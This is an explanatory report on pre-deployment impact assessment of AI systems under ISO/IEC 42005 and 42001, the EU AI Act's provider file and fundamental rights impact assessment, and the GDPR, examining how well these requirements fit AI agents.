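# Impact assessment of AI systems before deployment: what evidence is required, and how well the requirements fit AI agents

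## What is an AI impact assessment, and what is an agent?

An AI impact assessment is a formal, documented process in which an organisation considers how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and societies, usually beginning before the system is put to use. For example, a city housing office that plans to rank applicants with software would write down who the applicants are, how the ranking could go wrong, who would be affected and what the office will do about these risks. Governments, standards bodies and companies have adopted versions of this process, and in some cases the law requires it.

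Impact assessment was developed around systems that give an official a score, a forecast or a recommendation. An agent is a newer kind of system that is given a goal, chooses a series of steps and carries them out in other software, for instance by sending messages, changing records or making payments. It is not yet clear how well an assessment written beforehand can work for such a system.

### The definition, part by part

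The main international reference is ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*. ISO and IEC, the two bodies that write most of the world's technical standards, released it on 28 May 2025 as guidance for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI systems. The final draft, from January 2025, describes an AI system impact assessment as a "formal, documented process" by which such an organisation considers "the impacts to individuals, groups of individuals and societies".

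"Formal" means that the organisation decides in advance who does the assessment, when they do it, and who approves the result. A developer's private misgivings or a single meeting about ethics would not qualify. "Documented" means that there is a written record that someone else can check later. ISO/IEC recommend documenting both the procedure and each completed assessment.

The definition covers impacts on people, including benefits as well as harms. One applicant may lose a flat because of a wrong ranking, a whole group of applicants may rank lower than it should, and a city may become more segregated. The definition does not cover the organisation's own losses, such as a fine or lawsuit that may follow from harm to applicants.

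The weakest part of the definition in the draft of 42005 is its verb, since the organisation only "considers" impacts. In ISO/IEC's older *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), known as 42001, impacts are "identified, evaluated and addressed". A definition imposes no duty by itself, but an organisation that notes a harm and goes ahead regardless has arguably considered it, though it has plainly not addressed it.

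### Neighbouring exercises

Several other procedures look similar on paper, and organisations often run them side by side. The question behind each is different.

| Exercise | Question | In the case of the housing software |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | What could this system do to people, and how should the organisation respond? | Which applicants could lose a home through a wrong ranking? |
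| Risk assessment | How likely is each unwanted event, and how bad would it be? | How often will the ranking fail, and how serious is a failure? |
| Conformity assessment | Does the system meet a fixed set of requirements? | Has the supplier shown that the software meets the legal requirements for such products? |
| Audit | Does independent evidence show that the organisation met the criteria? | Did staff follow the office's own rules for using the ranking? |
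| Model evaluation | How does the model perform on set tasks under set conditions? | How often does it agree with experienced officers on 1,000 past cases? |

Impact assessment is hardest to distinguish from risk assessment. Article 3 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it more broadly as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, observes that EU law on digital technology does not distinguish between risk assessment and impact assessment, and he uses the terms interchangeably. ISO and IEC do distinguish them. According to the introduction to ISO/IEC 42005, an organisation works out the effects on people and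 then includes them in its overall risk assessment. This separation is useful because an organisation assessing only its own risks can omit a harm that costs the organisation nothing, as when the people harmed cannot sue or take their custom elsewhere.

In the AI Act, conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements for such systems. It overlaps with impact assessment because, as Mantelero points out, effects on fundamental rights are one element of conformity assessment. But a system can meet every requirement and still do harm in a particular town because of who lives there or how the staff use it.

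ISO/IEC 42001 defines an audit as a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence and judging it objectively against criteria. An organisation may audit itself. The criteria can include the impact assessment, in which case the auditor checks whether the organisation did the assessment and kept the commitments it made in it.

Model evaluation supplies evidence to all of these. Its results hold only for the conditions of the test, which matters a good deal for agents. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) note in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* that public benchmarks such as AgentBench and WebArena score a language model inside a fixed set of surrounding software. A company buys a finished product with different surrounding software, over which the company has little control.

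### Where the idea came from

The oldest model for AI impact assessment is environmental impact assessment. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to evaluate how a proposed action would affect the "quality of the human environment" and to report the results in an environmental impact statement. A second model, privacy impact assessment, has been an important tool since the mid-1990s, according to Mantelero. A related European requirement is the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires before an organisation processes personal data in a way that is likely to be high-risk. A third model is human rights impact assessment, which companies have applied to projects such as mines.

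Proposals aimed at algorithms followed in 2017 and 2018. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst suggested "algorithmic impact statements" for predictive policing. In February 2018, the AI Now Institute's post *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018) proposed the idea to a task force that New York City was about to announce. Two months later, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* by Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) set out a full procedure for public agencies. An agency would first publish its definition of an automated decision system, then disclose the purpose, reach and timetable of each existing or proposed system. It would assess each system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to affected communities, and propose a plan for giving outside researchers access. The public could comment on all this and challenge inadequate assessments, and the agency would have to renew its assessments over time.

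The publicity was deliberate, as Reisman and colleagues objected that organisations do not share DPIAs with the public and that the DPIA has no built-in review by outside researchers. They acknowledged that the precedent, environmental impact statements, has by no means solved environmental degradation, but wrote that observers credit the statements with making federal agencies more sensitive to environmental values and with informing the public. This is evidence that the statements affected what officials pay attention to, but it does not show that less harm occurred.

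Governments adopted a leaner version of the idea. Canada was an early adopter, and *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* describes its version as a checklist-style assessment that is compulsory for federal agencies that use algorithms. In the EU, the European Parliament secured a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) during the negotiations over the AI Act. Mantelero judged that the European Commission's original proposal had not adequately built the protection of fundamental rights into its risk-based model. Article 27 of the Act requires certain organisations to carry out a FRIA before they first use a high-risk system.

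### Provider, deployer and the moment before deployment

Article 3 of the AI Act defines two roles that recur throughout these rules. A provider develops an AI system, or has somebody else develop it, and supplies it under its own name, whether for money or free. A deployer uses the system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. The firm that sells the ranking software is a provider, and the housing office is a deployer. An organisation that builds a system for its own use is both.

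The division matters because the provider knows how it built and tested the software, while the deployer knows the applicants, the staff and the pressure they work under. The intended purpose connects the two. It is the use for which the provider intends the system, including the context and conditions of use, as the provider describes it in instructions, sales material and technical documentation. When the European Union amended the Act in 2026, its new account of safety components also left it to the provider to determine the purpose.

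An assessment limited to the intended purpose would miss a good deal, so the Act also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. This is use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour, such as an official consulting the housing ranking to decide on evictions. It may also result from interaction with other systems, "including other AI systems", a phrase that is relevant to agents.

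Assessing an AI system before deployment means judging it before anyone has seen it work in its setting. Reisman and colleagues favored doing so because the agency still has bargaining power. Before it signs a contract, it can negotiate changes, and the public and elected officials can object. As a warning, they cited New Orleans, where Palantir gave the police department its data analysis platform for free. The gift bypassed ordinary procurement, which made it less visible to the city council. After the arrangement came to light, the mayor's office declined to renew it. They concluded that a system should be assessed before deployment however the agency acquired it.

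Mantelero adds that developers who compare the risks of several design options early can discard the ones that protect people least. He contrasts this with human rights impact assessment, which companies have mainly used after a situation had become critical.

At this early date, the assessor has the least evidence about real use. ISO/IEC recommend assessment throughout a system's life, from design to monitoring after release. In the final draft of 42005, they also list changes that should make an organisation consider reassessment, including a new use, new data or a new operating environment, and they advise completing the new assessment before the change goes live. Such a change is a reassessment trigger. The scheme works if the organisation can recognise these triggers when they occur.

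### What makes a system an agent

Article 3 of the AI Act, as it stood in May 2026, contains 68 definitions but does not define "agent". A workable definition comes from a global bank whose innovation laboratory compared ten agent products. Ali and colleagues report that the bank defines agentic AI as serving the goals of a person or another program by "autonomously formulating and executing a sequence of actions" that call on other software and change its state. This is one institution's wording, but the system's autonomy and its effect on other software can be checked separately.

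One distinguishing feature of an agent is that its language model chooses the order of steps. After reading a complaint, for example, the model may look up an account, ask a question or escalate the case, and its next step depends on the result. In an ordinary automated workflow, a programmer fixes the order in advance, although a language model may carry out some of the steps, such as summarising the complaint.

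The other mark of an agent is that it changes the state of another system, so that a record, a mailbox or a bank balance is different afterwards. For example, a shop receives an email about a late parcel. A chatbot drafts a reply offering a refund, and an employee reads it, corrects the amount and sends it. An agent with access to the mailbox and the payment service finds the order, issues the refund and sends the reply itself. The text of the two emails may be identical, but a mistake in the chatbot's draft can be corrected before it is sent, while the agent's mistake leaves the customer with the money and a written promise, and the shop with an error in its accounts. Ali and colleagues see the higher risk in such changes because errors spread into records, workflows and later decisions.

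Real products do not divide neatly into agents and non-agents. Most of the corporate deployments that Ali and colleagues observed were fixed workflows with some agentic steps. A system that searches and summarises on its own initiative but alters nothing has only the first mark of an agent. An assessor therefore learns little from a product's label and needs to know which decisions the system makes while running and what it can alter.

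The shop's agent also illustrates the remaining terms. The *model* is the trained language model that produces the next piece of text or the next instruction. The *scaffold* is the software that turns the model into an agent by giving it instructions, memory and access to other programs (in a test setting, Ali and colleagues call it a harness). A *tool* is a program that the agent can call, here the mailbox, the order database and the payment service. The *action space* is everything the agent can do with its tools and permissions. A payment tool with a ceiling of 50 euros gives the agent a different action space from the same tool without a ceiling, even if the model is the same. A *trajectory* is the full record of one run: the agent read the email, queried the database, found the parcel nine days late, refunded 40 euros, sent the reply and closed the case.

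Ali and colleagues put the same parts into the standard notation for sequential decisions:

aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ; θ)

mₜ₊₁ = μ(mₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

sₜ₊₁ ~ T(· | sₜ, aₜ)

At step *t* the agent receives an observation *o*, such as the customer's email or the result of a query, and holds a memory *m*. The policy π, which depends on the underlying model θ, selects the next action *a* from the action space. The function μ then updates the memory with what just happened. If the action was a tool call, the outside world moves from state *s* to a new state. The "~" means that the new state follows a probability distribution T, so the same action can have different results. The loop then repeats with a new observation.

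Only θ belongs to the model. The memory function and the list of tools come from the scaffold, T describes the shop's systems, and the observations include emails that customers have not yet written. Before deployment, an assessor can examine the model, list the tools and read the permissions, but the trajectories of real use do not exist yet. It is therefore unclear how much anyone can know in advance about a system that chooses its own steps.

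## What does the international standard ask an organisation to document?

ISO/IEC 42005 has two main parts. Clause 5 covers the process: when an organisation assesses a system, how broad the assessment is, and who approves the result. Clause 6 covers the written record, from a description of the system to the measures against harm. Five annexes follow, including an example template.

All of ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance. In ISO and IEC documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and the final draft uses "should" for its advice on the process. Organisations do not have to follow this advice unless a law or a contract makes it binding. They also cannot be certified against the standard, as *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) points out. Summaries can easily lose the distinction between requirements and recommendations. For example, the law firm CMS's guide, *ISO/IEC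 42005:2025*, uses "must" where the draft uses "should".

The full text is for sale, and Standards Australia's identical national edition, *Information technology* (2025), costs 213.50 Australian dollars for a single user. Free previews of the published standard contain the table of contents, introduction, scope and first few definitions. A preview of the final draft runs to clause 5.6 and is the public source for the recommendations on timing, scope and responsibilities. Voting on that draft ran from 19 February to 16 April 2025, and the published wording may differ in places. From clause 5.7 onwards, including all of clause 6, the free material consists of headings, plus summaries by outsiders such as CMS.

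### The process

ISO/IEC recommend that the organisation decide when to carry out assessments, in how much depth, and when it can reuse or revise an old one. They list factors that can affect these decisions, such as the law, contracts, the system's level of risk and customers' expectations, but set no interval or deadline. The process can also vary with how much risk the organisation is willing to take and with competition in its market. Two housing offices could therefore assess the same ranking software to very different depths and both be following the guidance.

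An organisation may also decide that some systems need no full assessment. If it reserves assessments for "high-risk" systems, it should document what counts as high-risk and what triggers an assessment. It can use a shorter version of the assessment to screen systems. Screening saves work on trivial systems, but it happens when the organisation knows least about the system, and a wrong answer may mean that nobody asks the remaining questions.

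An assessment can cover a whole AI system or one component that users work with directly. When several AI systems make up a larger one, the organisation should consider whether to assess them together. According to the draft, changing one component can alter how the whole system affects people.

Someone then has to set the scope, find the resources, gather the documents, report the results and set up the approval procedure. The draft advises considering experience, competence, role and access to information when assigning these jobs. Its clause on responsibilities does not mention independence, so the team that built a system may also assess it. Someone should also liaise with "interested parties", which ISO/IEC define broadly enough to include anyone who believes that a decision affects them. But the examples in the clause are mostly insiders: developers, sales and marketing staff, security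 and operations staff, lawyers and labour representatives. An applicant for a flat would fall under "other relevant interested parties". CMS go further and treat consultation with users and vulnerable groups as one feature of a good assessment.

Clause 5.7 covers thresholds for sensitive uses, restricted uses and "impact scales", which are presumably grades of severity. The draft defines a sensitive use as one that can do significant harm to individuals, groups or societies, and a restricted use as one limited by law, the organisation's own policy or a contract. The housing office might treat any ranking of applicants as a sensitive use and forbid staff to consult the ranking when deciding on evictions. According to CMS, an organisation should base its thresholds on the law, stakeholders' expectations, ethical frameworks and the state of the art. It should also document the next step when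 a use turns out to be sensitive or prohibited, such as escalation to senior staff or an additional review.

The remaining headings of clause 5 cover performing the assessment, analysing the results, recording and reporting, approval, and monitoring. According to CMS, the organisation's approval procedure should specify who signs off and when outside validation is needed, which would leave the organisation to set its own criteria for seeking that validation.

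The organisation also largely decides whether to publish. The draft advises it to keep its documentation of the process up to date and to make it available to interested parties "where appropriate". This falls well short of the public disclosure and comment that Reisman and colleagues wanted from public agencies.

### When to reassess

Clause 5.4.2 of the draft lists the reassessment triggers. An organisation should consider a new assessment when there is a change in any of the following, and the list is open-ended:

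- the intended use of the system, including who uses it;
- what customers expect;
- the data that the system uses;
- the complexity or type of the system;
- the system's performance;
- the environment in which the system operates;
- the law that applies;
- the organisation's contractual obligations;
- its internal policies;
- the people and organisations with an interest in the system;
- the places and sectors in which the organisation works or expects to work.

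ISO/IEC's advice to redo both the impact assessment and the risk assessment before a change goes live works for changes that the organisation controls. For example, the housing office can wait until the assessments are complete before extending the ranking to a second city. But when the change is a new court ruling, a shift in what tenants expect or a gradual fall in accuracy, which the office cannot postpone, the system is already running under the new conditions by the time anyone can reassess it. The clause contains no advice on whether to suspend the system in the meantime.

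The list also sets no minimum size for a change. A fall in accuracy from 91% to either 90% or 60% is a change in performance. The organisation decides which changes matter, and even then it need only "consider" reassessment. The list does not explicitly include an agent's tools and permissions, though a new payment tool could count as a change in the system's complexity.

### The written record

The headings of clause 6 list the items that belong in a completed assessment. Much of the detail available free of charge comes from a related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which the Bureau of Indian Standards has reproduced in full as an Indian standard. The table compares the two standards, since ISO/IEC 42001 has requirements and guidance on many of the same items. The kinds of entry (description, judgement or measurement) are inferred from the headings. For example, an organisation can describe where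 its software will run, has to judge who might misuse it, and can measure how often it is wrong.

| Item in clause 6 of 42005 | Kind of entry | Related text in 42001 | Level of proof in 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System description, functions and capabilities | Description, with measurement to support claims of capability | Design choices, hardware and software, how people interact with the system | None |
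| Purpose and intended uses | Description | Reasons for developing the system, and its goals | None |
| Unintended uses | Judgement | Reasonably foreseeable misuse | None |
| Data and its quality | Description of the data, measurement of its quality | Origin, last update, labelling, known or possible bias | The organisation's own requirements for data quality |
| Algorithms and models | Description, with measurement of performance | Type of model, training, evaluation | The organisation's own criteria for testing and release |
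| Deployment environment: area, languages, complexity, constraints | Description | Technical and social setting, jurisdictions | None |
| Interested parties | Judgement about who is affected | Relevant demographic groups; needs of children, older people, disabled people and workers | None |
| Benefits and harms | Judgement, with some measurement | Positive and negative effects on people and societies | The organisation's own evaluation criteria |
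| Failures and foreseeable misuse | Judgement, with measurement from tests | Predictable failures, their effects and the remedies | Error rates that the organisation finds acceptable |
| Measures to address harms and benefits | Description, and a judgement that the measures will work | Controls, whose effectiveness the organisation must monitor | The organisation's own risk criteria |

The organisation sets any level of proof. ISO/IEC 42001's guidance on testing is the most specific. It advises an organisation to document its testing methods, how well the test data represent the intended use, and which error rates are acceptable, but it gives no figures. If the system misses its targets, the organisation should reconsider or manage several things, including the performance requirement itself. The housing office could therefore respond to a failed test by fixing the software, narrowing its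 use, or lowering the requirement. *Why consider AI system impact assessments*, an article from the British technology trade association techUK, mentions guidance in 42005 on performance metrics and validation procedures for models, but the article cites no minimum either.

Benefits and harms take up about three of the roughly twelve pages of clause 6, more than any other topic, according to the published table of contents. Standards Australia lists eight subheadings: accountability, transparency, fairness and discrimination, privacy, reliability, safety, explainability, and environmental impact. CMS adds that the assessor should evaluate the magnitude and likelihood of each impact and document how objectives interact. For example, a simpler ranking formula may be easier to explain to applicants but less accurate.

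Most of these subheadings name qualities of a system. An assessor who worked only from them could discuss whether the ranking is transparent and reliable without recording what happens to a family that wrongly misses out on a flat. The guidance in 42001 addresses effects on people more directly. It covers effects on their legal position or life opportunities, their physical or psychological well-being, and their human rights. It also lists financial consequences and accessibility, neither of which has its own subheading in 42005.

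The heading over these items also changed during drafting. The marked-up final draft contains both "Actual and potential impacts" and "Actual and reasonably foreseeable impacts", and the published edition uses the second. The newer phrase is narrower, because almost any harm is possible but a sensible assessor could think of only some of them beforehand. This is fairer to the assessor, but it makes the record depend on how much the assessor knows about the system, which may not be much if the system is of a new kind.

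The draft's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse is similarly limited. It covers only the "readily predictable behaviour of intended users", whereas the AI Act's extends to foreseeable human behaviour in general. The official who consults the ranking to decide on evictions fits both definitions, but an outside attacker fits the draft's less well because he is not an intended user. This is a considerable gap for an agent that reads email from anyone, although an assessor could still record such an attack as a cause of failure.

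A further weakness is that 42005 lists topics without turning them into questions. *Impact Matters!* (2026), which presents a method for auditing AI projects, makes this criticism and points to UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment as guidance that contains questions. The example template in Annex E helps with layout, and its headings closely follow those of clause 6. An office could fill in the box for "unintended uses" with a single sentence or with a report of interviews with thirty members of staff.

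### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. Its main clauses are requirements, worded with "shall", and an outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets them.

Clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to define a process for assessing how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies. The assessment must determine the potential consequences of the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must consider the technical and social setting and the applicable jurisdictions. The organisation must document the result and consider it in its risk assessment. It can share the result with interested parties where appropriate, but the clause does not require this.

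Clause 8.4 of 42001 requires the organisation to carry out impact assessments at intervals it chooses, or when somebody proposes a significant change, and to keep the results. The matching clause on risk assessment also applies when significant changes "occur". Under this wording, a significant unplanned change, such as a fall in accuracy, triggers a new risk assessment, but the impact assessment could wait for its next planned date.

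Clause 6.1.4 of 42001 does not limit impact assessments to high-impact systems, although *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes the standard as requiring one where a system has a high potential impact. The guidance in Annex B advises organisations to define the circumstances that call for an assessment, such as how critical the system's purpose is, how automated it is and how sensitive its data are. In practice, this gives an organisation some room to leave minor systems out.

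Annex A adds 38 controls, which are measures for managing risk. Four of them concern impact assessment: having a process, documenting and keeping the results, assessing effects on individuals and groups, and assessing effects on society. An organisation may leave out a control if it justifies the omission in its statement of applicability. Annex B gives detailed guidance, including the advice on error rates and affected groups, but an organisation need not justify departing from it.

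A certificate shows that an organisation has a working process. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* likewise observes that 42001 governs an organisation's processes and leaves the definition of high or unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law. An auditor could confirm that the housing office assessed its software on schedule and filed the result. But neither clause 6.1.4 nor clause 8.4 specifies how much testing must support a statement that wrongful rejections will be rare.

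### The link to risk management

A third standard, ISO/IEC 23894, gives guidance on managing the risks of AI. ISO/IEC (2024) set out a cycle in which an organisation defines the scope and its risk criteria; identifies, analyses and evaluates the risks; chooses how to treat them; and monitors and records what happens, with consultation throughout. Annex B of 42005 explains how impact assessment differs from this cycle. techUK says that impact assessment identifies foreseeable effects and risk assessment sets strategies for dealing with them, but the two overlap, because clause 6.9 of 42005 also covers measures to address harms.

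42001 sets out the order of work more clearly. The organisation may use the impact assessment when it analyses the consequences of each risk. It then assesses the likelihood "where applicable", compares the result with its own criteria, and decides which risks to treat first. The process must allow repeated risk assessments to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". This requirement limits which methods the organisation can use, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is needed.

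*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) says that 42001 manages risk to the organisation, while 42005 is closer in spirit to European law on fundamental rights. This is partly right. Clause 6.1.2 of 42001 expressly requires the organisation to assess consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself, but the risks it must first identify are those that help or hinder its own AI objectives. If the housing office's only objective is to clear its waiting list faster, wrongly rejecting a family may not count as a risk unless the separate impact assessment includes it.

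Under clause 6.1.3, designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk. The organisation must set its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. If the housing office found that its software wrongly rejected one applicant in fifty, its managers could accept that error rate and the office would still conform to 42001, provided the rate met the office's criteria and broke no law.

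## What does European Union law require before a high-risk system is used?

ISO/IEC's standards are voluntary, and an organisation that adopts them sets most of its own criteria. The AI Act makes part of the same work a legal duty for high-risk systems and divides it between provider and deployer. The provider must compile a file on the system before putting it on the market. Certain deployers must then assess how their own use of the system could affect people's rights (the FRIA).

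A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift, or is itself such a product, as some medical software is. It is also high-risk if it serves a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring, law enforcement or access to public benefits. The housing office's ranking software would probably count under public benefits, but an agent that can do many jobs is harder to classify. The duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027.

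### The provider's file

Article 9 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the AI system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the AI system for its intended purpose. It must estimate how serious the risks are, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. Once the AI system is on the market, the provider must revise this analysis with data from real use.

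The provider must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it cannot remove, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article sets no numerical threshold, and the provider makes the initial judgement.

Article 9 covers only the risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. For example, the provider of the ranking software would have to deal with a formula that misreads irregular incomes, but it could only warn against a housing office having too few staff to check the rankings. This limit is a good reason to have a second file.

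The provider must test the system before it goes on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined beforehand. For example, the provider might decide that the software may wrongly reject at most 1 in 200 eligible applicants. If the test shows that it wrongly rejects 1 in 50, the software has failed. As under ISO/IEC 42001, the provider chooses its own threshold, but the Act requires it to do so before it knows the result.

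Article 11 requires the provider to write all this up as technical documentation and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include:

- the intended purpose, the version, and how the system interacts with other software, including other AI systems;
- how the provider built the system, which third-party models or tools it used, and the main design choices and assumptions;
- where the data came from and how the provider selected and labelled them;
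- the testing procedures, the test data, and the metrics for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory effects;
- test logs and all test reports, with dates and the signatures of the people responsible;
- the expected accuracy, both overall and for the specific groups on whom deployers will use the system;
- foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk;
- the measures for human oversight;
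- an explanation of why the performance metrics suit this system;
- the risk management system and the plan for monitoring after sale.

Annex IV is the most demanding list of evidence so far. A supplier that claimed 95% accuracy would have to produce the signed report behind the figure and explain why accuracy is a suitable measure. But the annex sets no minimum accuracy or test size, so a supplier could report a small test on convenient data under the same heading as a large one.

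This documentation is for the authorities and any outside body that checks the system. The deployer receives a much shorter document, the instructions for use required by Article 13. The instructions must include the system's intended purpose, the accuracy the provider found in testing, and the circumstances that could change that accuracy. They also cover known or foreseeable risks, the input data the system needs, the measures for human oversight and, where appropriate, performance for specific groups. The Act does not entitle the deployer to the test reports.

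Before sale, the provider must also complete the conformity assessment. For most uses in Annex III, it does this alone, through a procedure called internal control. It checks its own quality management and technical documentation, and confirms that it designed the system as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. An independent "notified body", approved by a member state, takes part in assessing some biometric systems and products whose own legislation requires it. So nobody outside the supplier would have to examine the housing software before the first city bought it.

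Technical standards are meant to make these duties more precise. If a provider follows a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the provider meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. The draft European standard for risk management is prEN 18228. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the drafters finished it in December 2025 and submitted it to the European Commission ahead of a public enquiry. A revised scope was still awaiting approval in February 2026.

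The draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, and ETUC notes that it explicitly considers the needs of vulnerable people. This brings it closer to Article 9 than ISO/IEC 42001 is, because ISO/IEC 42001 starts from the organisation's own objectives.

### The deployer's file

Article 27 contains the FRIA. The compliance firm Holistic AI reproduces the text as amended in 2026 in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-risk AI Systems*. Three groups of deployers owe an assessment before they first use a high-risk system from Annex III:

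- bodies governed by public law;
- private organisations that provide public services;
- deployers of systems that assess people's creditworthiness, or that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

Many deployers of high-risk systems are outside these groups. A private company that uses a high-risk system to screen job applicants does not need a FRIA, but a city council using the same software does. Systems used in critical infrastructure, such as the water supply, are exempt regardless of who runs them. Regulated products on the first route are also exempt, because Article 27 applies only to Annex III. For example, a public hospital would not need a FRIA for a diagnostic device that is high-risk only as a medical product.

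A provider can also conclude that its system, although intended for a use listed in Annex III, poses no significant risk and meets the conditions for an exemption. The system then does not count as high-risk, and its deployers do not have to carry out a FRIA. The provider must document this conclusion before selling the system, and the authorities can request the documentation. The housing software could not use this exemption, because the 2024 text excludes any system that profiles people.

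Article 27(1) lists six elements, from (a) to (f). The table shows what the housing office might write under each and where it would get the information.

| Element | Possible entry by the housing office | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The processes in which the deployer will use the system, in line with its intended purpose | Officers consult the ranking before they offer a flat | The office, within the purpose that the provider has set |
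| (b) The period and frequency of use | Every vacancy for the next two years | The office |
| (c) The people and groups likely to be affected | Applicants and their families, including disabled people and recent migrants | The office |
| (d) The specific risks of harm to them | Families with irregular incomes may rank too low | The provider's instructions for use and the office's local knowledge |
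| (e) How the deployer will carry out human oversight | A senior officer reviews every rejection | The provider's instructions for use |
| (f) What the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | The office suspends the ranking and reopens the affected cases | The office |

Three parts of the FRIA depend on the provider's file. The provider's intended purpose limits the description in (a), the risks in (d) must take account of the instructions for use, and the oversight in (e) must follow those instructions. If the supplier reports accuracy only for the average applicant, the office cannot tell from the instructions how often the software misjudges large families. The signed test reports might contain the answer, but the office has no right to see them.

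Recital 96 of the Act says that the relevant information is not limited to the instructions, so the deployer may look elsewhere. For example, the office could run the software on last year's applications and compare the rankings with its officers' decisions. This would be sensible, but neither the recital nor Article 27 requires it. A FRIA could therefore cover all six elements using only the supplier's claims.

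Element (f) is also limited because it concerns measures for when a risk materialises, such as handling a family's complaint after they lose a flat. Human oversight in (e) may prevent some of these losses, but no element requires the deployer to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, or whether it should use the system at all.

Article 27 allows a deployer to rely on an earlier fundamental rights impact assessment, or on an impact assessment by the provider, in "similar cases". This saves a second housing office, for example, from starting again, but the article does not define similarity. Two cities may use identical software on very different populations, and the provider's assessment will contain little about either population.

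The duty to update arises when the deployer "considers" that one of the six elements has changed or is out of date, so the deployer decides when to reassess. An office that did not monitor its rankings could miss a fall in accuracy and therefore not update its assessment. The elements do not include the software version or the tools an agent can call, although a new payment tool would change the risks in (d). Separately, the provider must carry out a new conformity assessment if the system undergoes a "substantial modification".

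After completing the FRIA, the deployer notifies the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act, and submits the filled-out template. Article 27 does not require the deployer to wait for a reply or obtain approval. In the 2024 text, public authorities must also enter a summary of the findings in a mostly public EU database when they register their use of a system. A bank that assesses its credit-scoring system does not have to enter a summary.

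The two files may also have different supervisors. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, refined the powers of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. With some exceptions, the AI Office alone supervises a system built on such a model when the same company or group developed both. National authorities still supervise deployers outside that group. For example, if a housing office bought an agent from the company that developed the underlying model, the AI Office would supervise the provider and a national authority would receive the FRIA. The national authority might then need the AI Office's help to check a claim in the FRIA that came from the provider.

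### The Commission's draft template

Article 27 requires the AI Office to produce a questionnaire for deployers. The office published a draft on 16 November 2026, with input from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* explains that the questions follow the structure of Article 27(1), so they cover the same six elements. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the AI Office will also offer as an automated online tool.

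A draft explanatory notice accompanies the template, with guidance on which deployers must carry out a FRIA, when they must do it, and how it relates to the provider's duties. The guidance on the provider's duties matters most for the quality of the evidence, because a deployer needs to know what it can take from the provider and what it has to find out for itself. The European Commission mentions no separate questions for agents in its description of the two drafts.

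Anyone may comment until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also invited deployers to volunteer, by 4 December 2026, to try the template on one of their own systems. If it has to choose among volunteers, it aims for a balance of uses, sizes and types of deployer, and member states. The trial could show whether a deployer with no AI specialists can answer the questions. It would be weaker evidence of whether the answers are right, unless someone compared them with what the systems later did.

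Researchers had worked on the format before the draft appeared. Mantelero set out criteria for a model template in 2024, and in May 2026 he wrote a longer guide for EU-funded research projects, which is expressly not official EU guidance. That guide, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), separates planning, scoping and risk identification from risk analysis and management. Article 27 goes straight from identifying risks to oversight and remedies, with no step for rating one risk against another. This leaves the method to be set by the template or the deployer.

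### The data protection impact assessment

A deployer that must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) will often have to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) too. Article 35 of the GDPR places the DPIA duty on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. *DPIA*, an article in the Italian trade publication Cyber Security 360, lists three typical cases that require one: systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, large-scale processing of sensitive data or criminal records, and large-scale monitoring of public places.

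European data protection authorities added nine criteria in 2017, and a DPIA is normally necessary when two of them apply. An AI system that evaluates people almost always meets at least two, according to Cyber Security 360. The housing office could therefore expect to need a DPIA.

A DPIA must contain at least four things:

- a systematic description of the processing and its purposes;
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes;
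- an assessment of the risks to the rights and freedoms of the people whose data are involved;
- the measures planned to address the risks, including safeguards and security.

The second item has no equivalent among the six elements of the FRIA. To show necessity, the housing office would have to explain why it needs to process each applicant's medical history, and whether a simpler ranking would be enough. The DPIA therefore comes closer than the FRIA to addressing whether the office should use the software at all.

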